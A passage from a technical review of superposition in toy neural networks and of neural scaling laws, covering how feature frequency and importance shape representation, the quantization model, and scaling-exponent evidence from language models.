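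The solution depends on the kurtosis k, which is the mean fourth power of a feature's value divided by its squared variance. Kurtosis rises as features become rarer, and equals 9/(5p) for strengths uniform between −1 and 1. The network gives feature i its own dimension if v_i > λ and drops it if v_i < 2λ/(k − 1), where λ is set so that the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. Between these limits, the feature shares dimensions with other features. The limits coincide at p = 0.6, and no features share dimensions when features are more frequent than that.

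Scherlis and colleagues give formulas for one unusual feature among otherwise identical ones, in which rarity affects the two limits very differently. The table applies the formulas to six features in three dimensions, with v = 1 for the other five.

| Frequency of all features | Unusual feature dropped if its v is below | Dedicated dimension if its v is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 2.1 |
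| 0.01 | 0.018 | 2.5 |

In this model, as features become rarer, the threshold below which a feature is dropped falls towards zero, so unimportant features are less likely to be dropped. Rarity hardly changes how much larger a feature's coefficient must be for it to get its own dimension, and that threshold approaches 2.5.

The same derivation works if each feature has its own frequency, an extension that Scherlis and colleagues do not make and that is this report's own. With strengths uniform between −1 and 1, the limits become

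dropped if v_i < 30λ / (9 − 5p_i)

dedicated if v_i > 3λ / p_i

For rare features, the first limit is about 3.3λ whatever their frequency. The second depends strongly on frequency. A feature active on 10% of inputs needs a coefficient of 30λ to get a dedicated dimension, and one active on 0.1% needs 3,000λ. As in the two-feature case, a feature's own frequency hardly affects whether the network drops it, but a more frequent feature gets its own dimension more easily. This holds in both models because sharing a dimension causes errors only when two features are active together.

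Scherlis and colleagues also mapped the capacities in the network of Elhage and colleagues and found the same three outcomes, but with a different transition between them. Capacity rises smoothly with v_i in the squaring model, but in this network it stays close to 1/2 over a wide range, presumably because features form antipodal pairs.

When the network of Elhage and colleagues represents six features in three dimensions, a feature shares a dimension even if it is orders of magnitude more important than any other. With six features in five dimensions, it gets its own. The likely reason is that six features fit exactly into three antipodal pairs. If one feature had its own dimension, the network would have to fit the other five into two dimensions, either by arranging them in a pentagon, which adds errors, or by dropping one. Whether an important feature gets its own dimension can therefore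 depend on how well the other features fit into the remaining dimensions.

### Dedicated neurons

Nothing in the networks above favours the neuron axes, so a feature with a dedicated dimension need not have a dedicated neuron. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer, which makes each neuron a meaningful unit. They trained this version with ten features, five neurons and importance 0.75^i, and kept the best of 1,000 networks at each frequency.

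| Frequency of every feature | Dedicated neurons | Use of the other neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and above | 5 | none left |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 3 features in 2 neurons |
| 0.15 | 2 | 5 features in 3 neurons |
| 0.12 | 1 | 6 features in 4 neurons |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 8 features in 5 neurons |
| 0.04 and below | 0 | each feature uses a pair of neurons |

When feature frequencies are between 0.2 and 0.5, the network has three dedicated neurons, one for each of the three most important features. As features become rarer, it loses these dedicated neurons one after another. Five neurons can form exactly ten pairs, so in the last arrangement each of the ten features has its own pair.

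This network only has to reproduce its input, and the hidden ReLU makes that harder. If the hidden neurons have biases, training makes the biases positive so that the neurons behave linearly. Elhage and colleagues therefore switched to computing the absolute value of each feature, a task that needs the ReLU. One feature normally requires two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values. The experiment has 100 features and 40 neurons, and feature i has importance 0.8^i.

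When features are frequent, each neuron represents a single feature. At intermediate frequencies, many neurons still do, but some respond to many features. The most important features tend to have dedicated neurons. At lower frequencies, more neurons are shared. Many shared neurons have a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for one or more secondary features, so their strongest activations come almost entirely from the primary feature.

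Forty neurons could compute the absolute values of the 20 most important features without sharing neurons between features. Feature i has importance 0.8^i, so those 20 account for 98.8% of the total importance. Sharing therefore lets the network reduce errors on the remaining 80 features, which account for just over 1%. This extreme case is useful, but it provides little evidence about tasks whose less important features make up a larger share of the total.

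Some of the shared neurons treat their two features unequally. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, a neuron receives the first feature with weight 2 and the second with weight −1/2, and its output weights are 1/2 and 2. If the first feature has value 1, the neuron sends the correct value of 1 to the first output but 4 to the second. If the second feature has value −1, the neuron sends 1 to the second output and only 1/4 to the first. Nearly all the interference therefore affects the second feature. Another neuron inhibits the second output whenever the first feature would disturb it, and the output ReLU sets any negative result to zero. Such a code could protect the more important of two features without giving it a neuron of its own.

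### Unequal frequencies in training

Jain (2024), in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, varied the frequencies of all features at once. The first networks had five features and two dimensions, and Jain trained eight of them from different random seeds in each of four scenarios. The most important features were the most frequent in the first scenario and the rarest in the second. In the third, Jain assigned frequencies at random. In the fourth, all features were equally important, and frequency fell from one feature to the next.

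None of these networks represented more than four of the five features, and many represented about three. Jain then trained networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions and reported the Frobenius norm of W, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The square of this norm, given in the last column, equals the number of represented features if each of them has a direction of length 1.

| Scenario | Frobenius norm | Features implied |
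|---|---|---|
| Equal frequencies | 7.55 | 57 |
| Most important features most frequent | 4.98 | 25 |
| Most important features rarest | 6.60 | 44 |
| Random frequencies | 5.75 | 33 |
| Equal importance, falling frequency | 6.43 | 41 |

Jain concludes that networks represent the most features when frequencies are equal. The evidence is weak because the scenarios may also differ in average frequency, which affects how features share dimensions even when all features are alike. The equal-frequency run represented 57 features in 20 dimensions, more than the 40 that antipodal pairs can hold, so its features were probably quite rare. The pentagon experiment is also a counterexample, since it shows that a network can represent all five features in two dimensions when their frequencies differ moderately.

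The difference between the first two scenarios is more informative. In the first, the most important features were also the most frequent, and they tended to get dedicated dimensions. In the second, the most important features were the rarest, and every represented feature shared dimensions, including the most important one. The pair formula predicts this, since collisions between features that are both frequent and important add the most to the loss. The result also counts against Jain's suggestion that importance matters more than frequency for getting a dedicated dimension, since the most important feature in the second scenario did not get one.

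In the fourth scenario, where all features were equally important, the network dropped the few most frequent features and represented the rarer ones. Jain expected the opposite and had no explanation for the result.

A commenter on the post suggested that the bias takes over features that are present on nearly every input. The variance formula from the two-feature example can test this. Dropping a feature and outputting its mean leaves an error of p/3 − p²/4, which rises until p = 2/3 and then falls. Below two thirds, dropping a more frequent feature always leaves a larger error. Above it, the bias helps only slightly, reducing the error from 0.111 at the peak to 0.083 for a feature that is always active, because the bias cannot predict how strong the feature will be. Dropping a feature active on a third of inputs also leaves an error of 0.083. So even if the most frequent feature were always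 active, under this explanation the network should still drop features rarer than one third first.

In the first scenario, the most frequent features were also the most important, and an importance advantage of one third is enough to offset the fall from 0.111 to 0.083. This weakens Jain's objection that the effect did not occur when importance varied.

Another reader proposed that frequent features take up too much room, so that leaving one out makes space for several rarer ones. This can happen even when the omitted feature is active on less than two thirds of inputs. In one example, three equally important features are active on 50%, 40% and 40% of inputs, and there is one dimension, which at most two of them can share. Dropping the most frequent feature and pairing the other two gives a loss of 0.158, while pairing the most frequent feature with one of the others gives 0.160. But if the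 frequencies are 5%, 2% and 2%, dropping the most frequent feature gives a loss of 0.016 and keeping it gives 0.007, so the network should keep it.

Both explanations therefore require very frequent features, but Jain does not state how frequent the features are. The puzzle is not evidence that networks drop the most frequent features when all features are fairly rare, as most features in a language model seem to be.

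### Under-training on rare features

Rare features also train more slowly, because each appears in few training batches and its direction receives few useful updates. Unfinished training can therefore look like superposition. Bal trained networks with 20 equally important features and 20 dimensions, enough to give every feature its own. After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of features still shared dimensions when the feature frequency was 5%, and about 82% did when it was 1%. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension and the loss was close to zero.

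Bal's features were all equally frequent, so they lagged together. With unequal frequencies, the common features would finish first, while the rare ones still overlapped with others. An experimenter who stopped training too early would see dedicated dimensions for frequent features and shared ones for rare features, which is also what the theory predicts for a fully trained network. If learning a feature depends on how many times it is active during training, a feature active on one input in 10,000 needs a hundred times as many steps as one active on one input in 100.

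Slow training could have reduced the number of features Jain's networks represented, but it cannot explain why the most frequent features were missing, since those train fastest. A simple check is to train for much longer and see whether the arrangement changes.

Bal also reports that a feature's fractional share of a dimension can be low even when the network represents the feature. With 160 features in 20 dimensions and a frequency of 1%, the network represented every feature, each overlapping slightly with many others. The squared lengths of the features' directions averaged 1.40, and the reconstruction loss was low. Yet each feature's share of a dimension was only about 0.08, which usually means that the network has dropped the feature. An experimenter therefore has to check the length of a feature's direction as well as its share to tell whether the feature was dropped or overlaps with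 many others.

### Importance that depends on context

In a real task, a feature may matter only in some contexts. *Conditional Importance in Toy Models of Superposition* tests whether features that are never important at the same time can share dimensions more easily. Its networks have 20 features and 10 dimensions. Each input is randomly assigned to one of two contexts, "comedy" or "tragedy". The first ten features count towards the loss only in a comedy, and the other ten only in a tragedy. The features are independent of the context.

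The networks represented about 16 to 18 features, roughly as many as networks trained with fixed importance. Features in the same group interfered as readily as features in different groups. This happens because an unimportant feature can still be active. For example, an exclamation mark may not matter in a comedy, but if it appears there, it still disturbs the readout of any feature that shares its direction. Because the context is independent of the features, the expected loss is the same as if each feature's importance were fixed at its average, as a commenter on the post pointed out.

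The result changed when the feature values themselves depended on the context, with one group of ten features always zero in a comedy and the other group always zero in a tragedy. The networks then represented all 20 features, with no interference within either group. Features that are never active together can share a dimension without interfering with each other, however important each one is.

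This suggests that a network could benefit from storing "repetition in a comedy" instead of "repetition" if it can detect the context. The narrower feature would be active less often and would never coincide with features specific to tragedies. Feature frequencies therefore depend partly on how the network divides up its input. *Conditional Importance in Toy Models of Superposition* does not show that networks learn such divisions by themselves, because the experimenter set the inactive features to zero.

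### Real word frequencies

Words differ in frequency and also tend to occur together, whereas artificial features are usually independent. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of network on Wikipedia text in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. Each feature records whether one of 10,000 words occurs in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. These are the most frequent words left after removing very common ones such as prepositions, so the very top of the frequency distribution is missing.

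Prieto and colleagues define a word as being in linear superposition if its direction overlaps with others but a linear decoder can still recover it, and in non-linear superposition if recovering it requires a non-linear decoder. In a network with 800 dimensions, when the decoder had to explain at least half of a word's variance, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition. Most of the remaining 5,405 words presumably missed this threshold with both decoders.

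The order fits the theory. A word that occurs in a share p of the blocks has variance p(1 − p), so among words that occur in fewer than half of the blocks, the more frequent ones cause more error when the network fails to reconstruct them. A linear decoder should recover those first. Words in linear superposition still have overlapping directions, so they don't each have a dedicated dimension. The names of the months, for example, overlap with one another, yet a linear decoder explains 98% of their variance.

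Overlap can even help if words occur together. The word "Beatles" is too rare to get a nearly independent dimension, and the network hardly reconstructs it when it is the only active word. In real text, the surnames of the band members and other related words contribute to its readout, and the network explains more than half of its variance. Prieto and colleagues found that the other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contain "Beatles". The ReLU and a negative bias suppress false readings when related words occur without "Beatles". The network can therefore reconstruct a rare feature if informative features occur with it. Calculations for independent features don't account for this effect.

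Correlation also makes the figure of 522 hard to interpret. Frequent words may be linearly recoverable because they are frequent, because other words predict them well, or both. Shuffling each word's occurrences across blocks would remove the correlations without changing any word's frequency. If the same words were still linearly recoverable after retraining on the shuffled data, frequency alone would be enough to explain the result.

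## Scaling laws when each feature takes its own slot

In language models trained on ordinary text, the way loss changes with model size gives indirect evidence about feature frequencies. Over a wide range of sizes, the loss falls roughly as a power law in the number of parameters, a pattern called a neural scaling law. If larger models do better because they have room for rarer features, the steepness of this law should depend on how unequal the frequencies are.

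Michaud and colleagues develop this idea in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. In their theory, each learned item takes up its own slot, all slots are the same size, and the network drops whatever doesn't fit. Frequency therefore affects only which items get a slot.

### The quantization model

The theory rests on three hypotheses. First, prediction requires many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, and a network has either learned a given quantum or it hasn't. Second, some quanta reduce the loss more than others, so a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first, and a larger network learns the same quanta plus some more. Third, the frequencies at which quanta are used in prediction follow a power law.

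In the simplest version, every prediction uses exactly one quantum. It uses quantum k with probability p_k = k^(−a)/ζ(a), where ζ(a) is the sum of k^(−a) over all k. A prediction has loss b if the network lacks the quantum it needs, and c if the network has it. These values are the same for all quanta, so frequency alone sets the order of learning. Once the network has learned the n most used quanta, its expected loss is

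L_n = c + (b − c) Σ_{k>n} p_k ≈ c + (b − c) n^(−(a−1)) / ((a − 1) ζ(a))

The constant c is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how many quanta the network learns. The rest of the loss is reducible and falls as n^(−(a−1)). The exponent a must be greater than 1, because otherwise the frequencies of infinitely many quanta would sum to infinity.

At a = 1.2, doubling the number of quanta n multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87. Halving this loss takes 32 times as many quanta.

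Michaud and colleagues get a law in the number of parameters by assuming that every quantum needs the same number of parameters. The number of quanta is then proportional to the number of parameters, so the parameter exponent is also a − 1.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that a network learns a quantum once the training set contains at least τ examples that use it. Among D examples, about D p_k use quantum k, so the rarest learnable quantum has frequency τ/D. The number of quanta learned, n, is therefore proportional to D^(1/a), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−(a−1)/a). At a = 1.2, doubling the data cuts the reducible loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes 64 times as much data. The loss falls with the same exponent in the number of steps in a single pass through the data, if the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

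Michaud and colleagues also consider a case in which rarer quanta matter more per use. On a sample that needs quantum k, a network without it has a loss of −log p_k, the loss from guessing by base rates, and a network with it has zero loss. The reducible loss is then a power law multiplied by a slowly growing logarithm. With a = 1.2 and a million learned quanta, their formula gives a local exponent of 0.15 instead of 0.2. Estimating a from that slope would give 1.15.

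### A task with known frequencies

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial task made of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network must determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits, out of 100, is odd or even. The input also includes 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on, to indicate which subtask applies. In the main experiment, the subtask frequencies followed a power law with a = 1.4. The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, and the training sets ranged from 10,000 to 5 million examples.

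The mean loss fell smoothly, roughly as a power law, while the loss on each subtask dropped abruptly at some network size or amount of data. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. Averaging over many sudden improvements can therefore produce a smooth scaling law.

The exponents matched the theory less well. The theory predicts an exponent of 0.29 for training steps, but Michaud and colleagues measured about 0.45. Part of the gap arose because rare subtasks took less time to learn than expected, with learning time growing as p^(−0.81) instead of p^(−1). Correcting for this raises the prediction only to 0.35. The limited number of subtasks probably explains some of the rest, because the remaining loss falls faster when the tail ends at rank 500 than when it is infinite. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that learning time should be inversely proportional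 to frequency only under plain stochastic gradient descent. Michaud and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the gradients.

Across different values of a, the parameter exponent was below a − 1 for small a and above it for large a. The data exponent was higher than predicted for small a. However, the number of subtasks learned did grow roughly as D^(1/a), as predicted, when the count included subtasks learned after test loss reached its minimum.

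The experiment shows that the mechanism can work when the data contain separate skills with power-law frequencies. It is a weak test of whether features need their own slots. Two subtasks never occur on the same input, so the collisions that raise the loss when features share slots in the toy networks can't happen.

### Evidence from language models

For natural text, Michaud and colleagues used seven Pythia language models, which have 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters and were trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or word fragments). They measured each model's loss on about 10 million test tokens. The mean loss of the six smaller models fell with an exponent of 0.083, which implies a = 1.083. They left the largest model out of the fit because it did not follow the trend.

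On some tokens, the loss dropped abruptly at one model size, as the theory predicts for a token that depends on a single quantum. On most tokens, the loss fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens depend on many quanta, each of which improves the prediction a little. They acknowledge that some of the abrupt drops could be noise, since they had only one training run per size. In the simplest version of the theory, every token has a loss of either b or c, but the measured losses did not form two groups.

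The most direct evidence on frequencies comes from clustering tokens by the mechanism the model uses to predict them. The gradient of the loss on a token shows how to change each parameter to improve that prediction. If two predictions rely on the same part of the network, their gradients should be similar. Michaud and colleagues computed gradients in the smallest Pythia model for 10,000 tokens that it predicted confidently and correctly, excluding tokens it could predict by copying a repeated phrase. They then grouped the tokens by the angles between their gradients.

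Many clusters were coherent. For example, one contained tokens that continue a numerical sequence. To estimate a, they sorted the clusters by size, repeated this for many choices of the number of clusters, and measured the slope of the upper envelope of the resulting curves. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the slope was about −1.24, compared with the −1.083 expected from the scaling law. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

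An error of 0.2 allows values of a from 1.04 to 1.44, and so parameter exponents from 0.04 to 0.44, a range that includes nearly every published value. The method may also be biased, since it gave a slope of about −1.1 on the parity task, where the true slope was −1.4. In addition, 10,000 tokens from the smallest model contain little information about the tail. A quantum used on one token in 100,000 would probably not appear in the sample, yet in the theory, larger models improve by learning quanta that smaller ones have not.

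### Exponents inferred from scaling laws

Under the theory, any published scaling exponent implies a value of a. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found a parameter exponent of 0.076, which implies a = 1.08. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) fitted a formula with separate terms for parameters, data and irreducible loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that formula's parameter exponent as about 0.34, which implies a = 1.34.

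After a network has learned the million most used quanta, the tail of remaining quanta accounts for a third of the reducible loss when a = 1.08, but less than 1% when a = 1.34.

Some of the disagreement comes from the irreducible loss, which Kaplan and colleagues left out of their formula. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (*On the origin of neural scaling laws*, 2026) refitted the six Pythia models with an irreducible loss included, and the exponent changed by nearly a factor of two. They argue that leaving it out makes exponents too small. If so, the Pythia models imply an a of roughly 1.16 instead of 1.08. This value is also uncertain, because six points are few for fitting a curve with three parameters.

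The data exponent x gives a second estimate of a, 1/(1 − x), which should agree with the first.

| Fit | Parameter exponent | Implied a | Data exponent | Implied a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 1.08 | 0.095 | 1.10 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 1.34 | 0.28 | 1.39 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, refit of the Hoffmann data | 0.347 | 1.35 | 0.367 | 1.58 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, two-layer language models | 0.365 | 1.37 | 0.503 | 2.01 |

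The theory requires the data exponent to be smaller than the parameter exponent, and only the original Hoffmann fit meets this condition. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) describes the two exponents as approximately equal in practice. Equal exponents fit better with the Domino model, a rival account in *Physics of Skill Learning* in which a network learns skills one after another and the exponents for parameters and training steps are the same. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many earlier studies and judged them too messy to settle the question.

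Even good agreement would not confirm the value of a. The inference assumes that larger models do better by learning rarer quanta, that the frequencies follow a power law, and that all quanta need equal capacity. If any of these assumptions is false, the formula still gives a value, but it is not a frequency exponent. Using that value as evidence that feature frequencies follow a power law would be circular.

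Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 edges, in which each step goes to a random neighbour. Neither the nodes nor the transitions between them have power-law frequencies. The loss still fell approximately as a power law, with exponents of 1.03 in parameters and 0.75 in data. Applying the quantization formulas to these exponents would give a = 2.03 and a = 4, even though the frequencies in the data are nearly equal.

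They also trained transformers on text generated by simplified language models. For text from a model that looks only at the previous token, the parameter exponent averaged 0.98. It fell to 0.55 for text from a one-layer transformer and 0.50 for text from a two-layer one. Token frequencies should be broadly similar in all three kinds of text, so they probably don't determine the exponent by themselves.

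### Whether quanta are discrete, and whether they are features

Michaud and colleagues say that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption. Language models often improve gradually, and it may be simpler to suppose that learning itself is gradual than that most tokens depend on many discrete quanta. The many-quanta explanation is also hard to test, because the sum of enough small steps looks like a smooth curve.

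Other evidence is mixed. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work that split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that weren't visible in the average. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that models gradually acquired internal features before they suddenly mastered a task, so an abrupt change in performance doesn't require an equally abrupt change inside the network.

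The scaling law doesn't require quanta to be discrete, so objections to discreteness don't refute the scaling argument. Suppose the loss on quantum k is a smooth function f(k/n), where n now stands for the scale of the model. The total loss is Σ k^(−a) f(k/n), which is still proportional to n^(−(a−1)), provided the loss on common quanta falls faster than n^(−(a−1)) as the model grows. A power law in the loss is therefore not evidence that quanta are discrete.

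The theory also simplifies by treating skills as separate contributions to the loss. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that this ignores how some skills build on others. A rare skill that many others require could be worth learning before a more common one. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the theory to explain why more expressive architectures might scale better, and assumes that an architecture may be unable to express some quanta, however common they are. In both cases, frequency alone does not predict which quanta a network lacks.

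Quanta also differ from the features that interpretability researchers look for. A feature is a property of the input, but Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as a module that does something, such as retrieving a fact or carrying out an algorithm. Continuing a numerical sequence might require one feature for the current number and another for the text being a list, and both features could serve many other skills. A feature used by several quanta is active whenever any of them is in use, so features and quanta need not have the same frequency exponent. The gradient clusters don't link quanta to features, because they group predictions and don't identify directions. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* reports that the discovered quanta often do not correspond to interpretable skills.

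### Slots and superposition

A theory with one slot per quantum is compatible with superposition, because Michaud and colleagues count slots in parameters, not dimensions. A layer with d inputs and d outputs has d² parameters, so if each quantum needs a fixed number of them, a wide layer can hold far more than d quanta, which would require superposition. Adler and Shavit's lower bound leads to a similar count of about log N parameters per computed feature.

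The theory also conflicts with superposition because it includes no interference between quanta, so learning one more never makes the network worse at using the others. It also gives all quanta the same capacity, whereas in the toy networks common or important features often get a whole dimension and others share dimensions.

Unequal slots would change the value of a inferred from the loss curve. Suppose the capacity that a quantum needs falls with its rank as k^(−1/2). The first n quanta then need capacity proportional to n^(1/2), and at a = 1.2 the reducible loss falls as the parameter count to the power −0.4 instead of −0.2. Someone who assumed equal slots would infer a = 1.4.

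The parameter exponent changes again if each quantum takes one dimension instead of a fixed number of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues count about 12 d² parameters per layer in a standard transformer of width d, so if depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters grows as d³ and the exponent is (a − 1)/3. The exponents 0.076 and 0.34 would then imply a = 1.23 and a = 2.02. If a network stores nearly all features with overlap, interference alone can make the loss fall as 1/width for a wide range of feature frequencies, and the exponent then hardly depends on a.

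### Scaling from the statistics of language

Some later theories start from statistics of text that researchers can measure without examining a network's internals. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) derives limits on scaling this way. If item frequencies follow a power law with exponent a above 1, the number of distinct items in a text of t tokens grows as t^(1/a), which is Heaps' law. If each new item also adds information absent from the earlier text, the total information in the text has a part that grows as t^θ, with θ = 1/a in the simplest case. This is Hilberg's hypothesis. It implies that further text still contains new information after a model has trained on t tokens, so the model's loss can't fall too quickly.

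Dębowski's example is the Santa Fe process, in which each token identifies an item and gives one random bit about it. The bit is unpredictable the first time the item appears and the same every time after that. He identifies Michaud and colleagues' model as a Santa Fe process with quanta as the items.

For more general text, Dębowski proves only upper limits on the exponents: 1 − θ for data and (1 − θ)/θ for parameters. For the Santa Fe process with independently drawn items, these limits equal the quantization model's exponents, (a − 1)/a and a − 1. Estimates from text compression put θ near 0.8, which gives limits of 0.2 for data and 0.25 for parameters. The exponents of Kaplan and colleagues are well below these limits, but those of Hoffmann and colleagues, 0.28 for data and 0.34 for parameters, are above them. Either θ is at most about 0.72 for the text Hoffmann and colleagues used, or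 one of the assumptions fails. Dębowski doubts that the number of parameters measures how much information a network stores, and he proves the step from Heaps' law to Hilberg's hypothesis only for Santa Fe processes.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data exponent from two measurements. The first is how the uncertainty about the next token falls towards its limit as the model sees more of the preceding text. The paper describes the gap between the uncertainty and this limit as shrinking as n^(−γ) for n preceding tokens. The second is how the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^(−β). In a training set of D tokens, sampling noise of order D^(−1/2) hides any weaker correlation. A model can therefore use context only up to a length proportional to D^(1/(2β)),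 and its reducible loss falls as D^(−γ/(2β)).

| Text | γ | β | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short generated stories) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

Transformers trained on different amounts of each text matched the predictions over most of the range. The predictions used no parameters fitted to the scaling curves, but γ is not fully independent of the models, because Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of trained networks. The longest usable context in their experiments was a few tens of tokens, far shorter than in current large models. The theory also makes no prediction for the number of parameters.

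It also requires that, within the usable context, a model's remaining errors shrink faster than the overall loss, much like the condition for smooth quanta. Here more data helps by extending the usable context, and the theory contains no ranking of features by frequency. The quantization formula would still convert the theory's two predicted exponents into a = 1.23 and a = 1.16. Both values are plausible for a feature distribution, even though Cagnetta and colleagues did not assume one.

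## Scaling laws when features overlap

In the quantization model, loss comes only from items that the network has no room for. If features can share dimensions, the network can keep far more of them, but their overlap also causes errors. Liu and colleagues found in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that when a network of width d represents nearly all features, its loss is roughly proportional to 1/d for a wide range of frequency distributions.

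### A toy network with adjustable superposition

Liu and colleagues used the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, with equally important and independent features. They drew the strength of each active feature uniformly between 0 and 2. By default, the feature frequencies added up to E = 1. Most networks had 1,000 features, 10 to 100 dimensions, and a frequency exponent a between 0 and 2. Others had 10,240 features and 8 to 1,024 dimensions.

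Feature frequencies normally affect how much superposition a trained network develops, so it is hard to tell whether the frequencies or the superposition changes the loss. Liu and colleagues separated the two by adding a weight-decay term with strength γ to the training rule. When γ is positive, the term shortens every feature's vector a little at each step, and when γ is negative, it becomes weight growth and pulls the length of every vector towards 1. They counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than 1/2.

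With enough weight decay, the networks represented only about as many features as they had dimensions, which is weak superposition. With weight growth, they represented nearly all features, which is strong superposition. Both results held at every value of a. In the earlier two-feature calculation, a small penalty such as weight decay could offset the benefit of storing a rare feature.

Under weak superposition, the loss fell slowly with width d, at a rate that depended on a. Under strong superposition, it fell roughly as 1/d when a was below about 1.5, and faster when a was larger.

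### Loss from dropped features

Suppose a network represents the n most frequent features perfectly and outputs zero for the rest. Each dropped feature then adds its frequency times its mean square strength, which is 4/3 here, so the loss is

L = (4/3) Σ_{i>n} p_i

This is the sum from the quantization model, with each dimension serving as one slot. If n = d, a > 1 and N is much larger than d, the sum is proportional to d^(−(a−1)).

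The measured losses were slightly higher than this formula gives, because the networks did not represent exactly the n most frequent features. In the nine settings closest to one dimension per feature, the fitted exponent was close to a − 1. Stronger weight decay made the networks represent fewer features than they had room for, and the loss no longer followed a clean power law.

At a = 1 or below, the formula gives no power law. With 1,000 features and a = 1, the dropped features account for 61% of all activations at 10 dimensions and 31% at 100, so a tenfold increase in width only halves the loss. In the larger networks, Liu and colleagues also tried frequencies that fall exponentially or linearly with rank, and neither produced a power law in the loss under weak superposition.

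### Loss from overlapping features

When the network represents every feature, the loss comes from interference and grows with the squared overlaps between feature directions. For N directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the mean squared overlap is at least

(N − d) / (d(N − 1))

This is about 1/d when N is much larger than d, the same as for random directions, and it does not depend on the feature frequencies.

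In d dimensions, at most d(d + 1)/2 directions can have equally small overlaps between all pairs. Liu and colleagues therefore expected about d²/2 features to be nearly orthogonal to one another, and the rest to overlap more.

The trained networks roughly matched this expectation. With weight growth, the lengths of the directions formed two groups, one above 1 and one below. Liu and colleagues call the features in the longer group "strongly represented". These were the most frequent features, about d²/2 of them, or all N if d²/2 was larger than N. Their mean squared overlap was close to the theoretical minimum. The remaining features were weakly represented and had larger overlaps, in some cases close to 1.

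Frequency therefore affects how well the network represents each feature, even when the network drops none. A network with 25 dimensions can strongly represent about 312 features, and it represents the others with similar directions. When two directions nearly coincide, the readout indicates that one of the two features is active but barely distinguishes between them.

Liu and colleagues summarise the strong regime with a fitted rule in which loss falls as a power of width, with an exponent equal to the larger of 1 and 2(a − 1).

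| Frequency exponent a | Width exponent, weak superposition | Loss left after doubling width | Width exponent, strong superposition | Loss left after doubling width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 87% | 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 71% | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 2 | 25% |

At a = 1.2, doubling the width halves the loss under strong superposition, but under weak superposition the loss falls as slowly as in the quantization model.

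Loss can fall as a power of width even when feature frequencies don't follow a power law. In the larger networks under strong superposition, the width exponent was 1.01 ± 0.05 for exponentially falling frequencies, 1.0 ± 0.1 for a power law with a = 1.2 and 0.89 ± 0.05 for linearly falling frequencies. Liu and colleagues also varied the activation density E between 1 and about 7.5 at a = 1. The loss grew roughly in proportion to E, but the width exponent stayed near 1.

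### Why the fitted rule is not a theorem

Liu and colleagues observed this rule but did not prove it, and they explain its two parts separately. If interference with strongly represented features causes most of the loss, the loss falls as 1/d. If weakly represented features cause most of the loss and their overlaps do not shrink with width, the loss is proportional to the total frequency of features beyond rank d²/2, which falls as d^(−2(a−1)).

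The measured exponents follow the larger of 1 and 2(a − 1), so these two contributions cannot simply be added. In a sum of two power laws, the one that falls more slowly dominates at large widths, so the exponent would approach the smaller value. At a = 1.2, the weakly represented features must therefore add less loss than this worst case, which would fall only as d^(−0.4). At a = 2, the interference between frequent features must fall faster than 1/d.

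Liu and colleagues suspect as much for large a. They call their division into two groups oversimplified and think a feature's overlaps probably grow continuously as its frequency falls. The overlaps of the most frequent features could then shrink faster than the average.

The rule also depends on the range of widths. With N = 1,000 features, d²/2 exceeds N once the width d passes 45, which is in the middle of the range used for the fit. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 to 150 dimensions, where every feature could be strongly represented. The exponent was again near 1 when a was below 1.5. It still rose for larger a, but stayed below 2(a − 1).

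### Results without forced weight growth

Weight growth forces the network to keep a direction for nearly every feature. A network trained only to reduce its error might drop some features instead. Guo and colleagues tested this by training the same toy network without weight decay or growth. The loss fell roughly as 1/d only above the critical width at which the network starts to represent every feature. Below that width, the network dropped features and the loss fell slowly with width.

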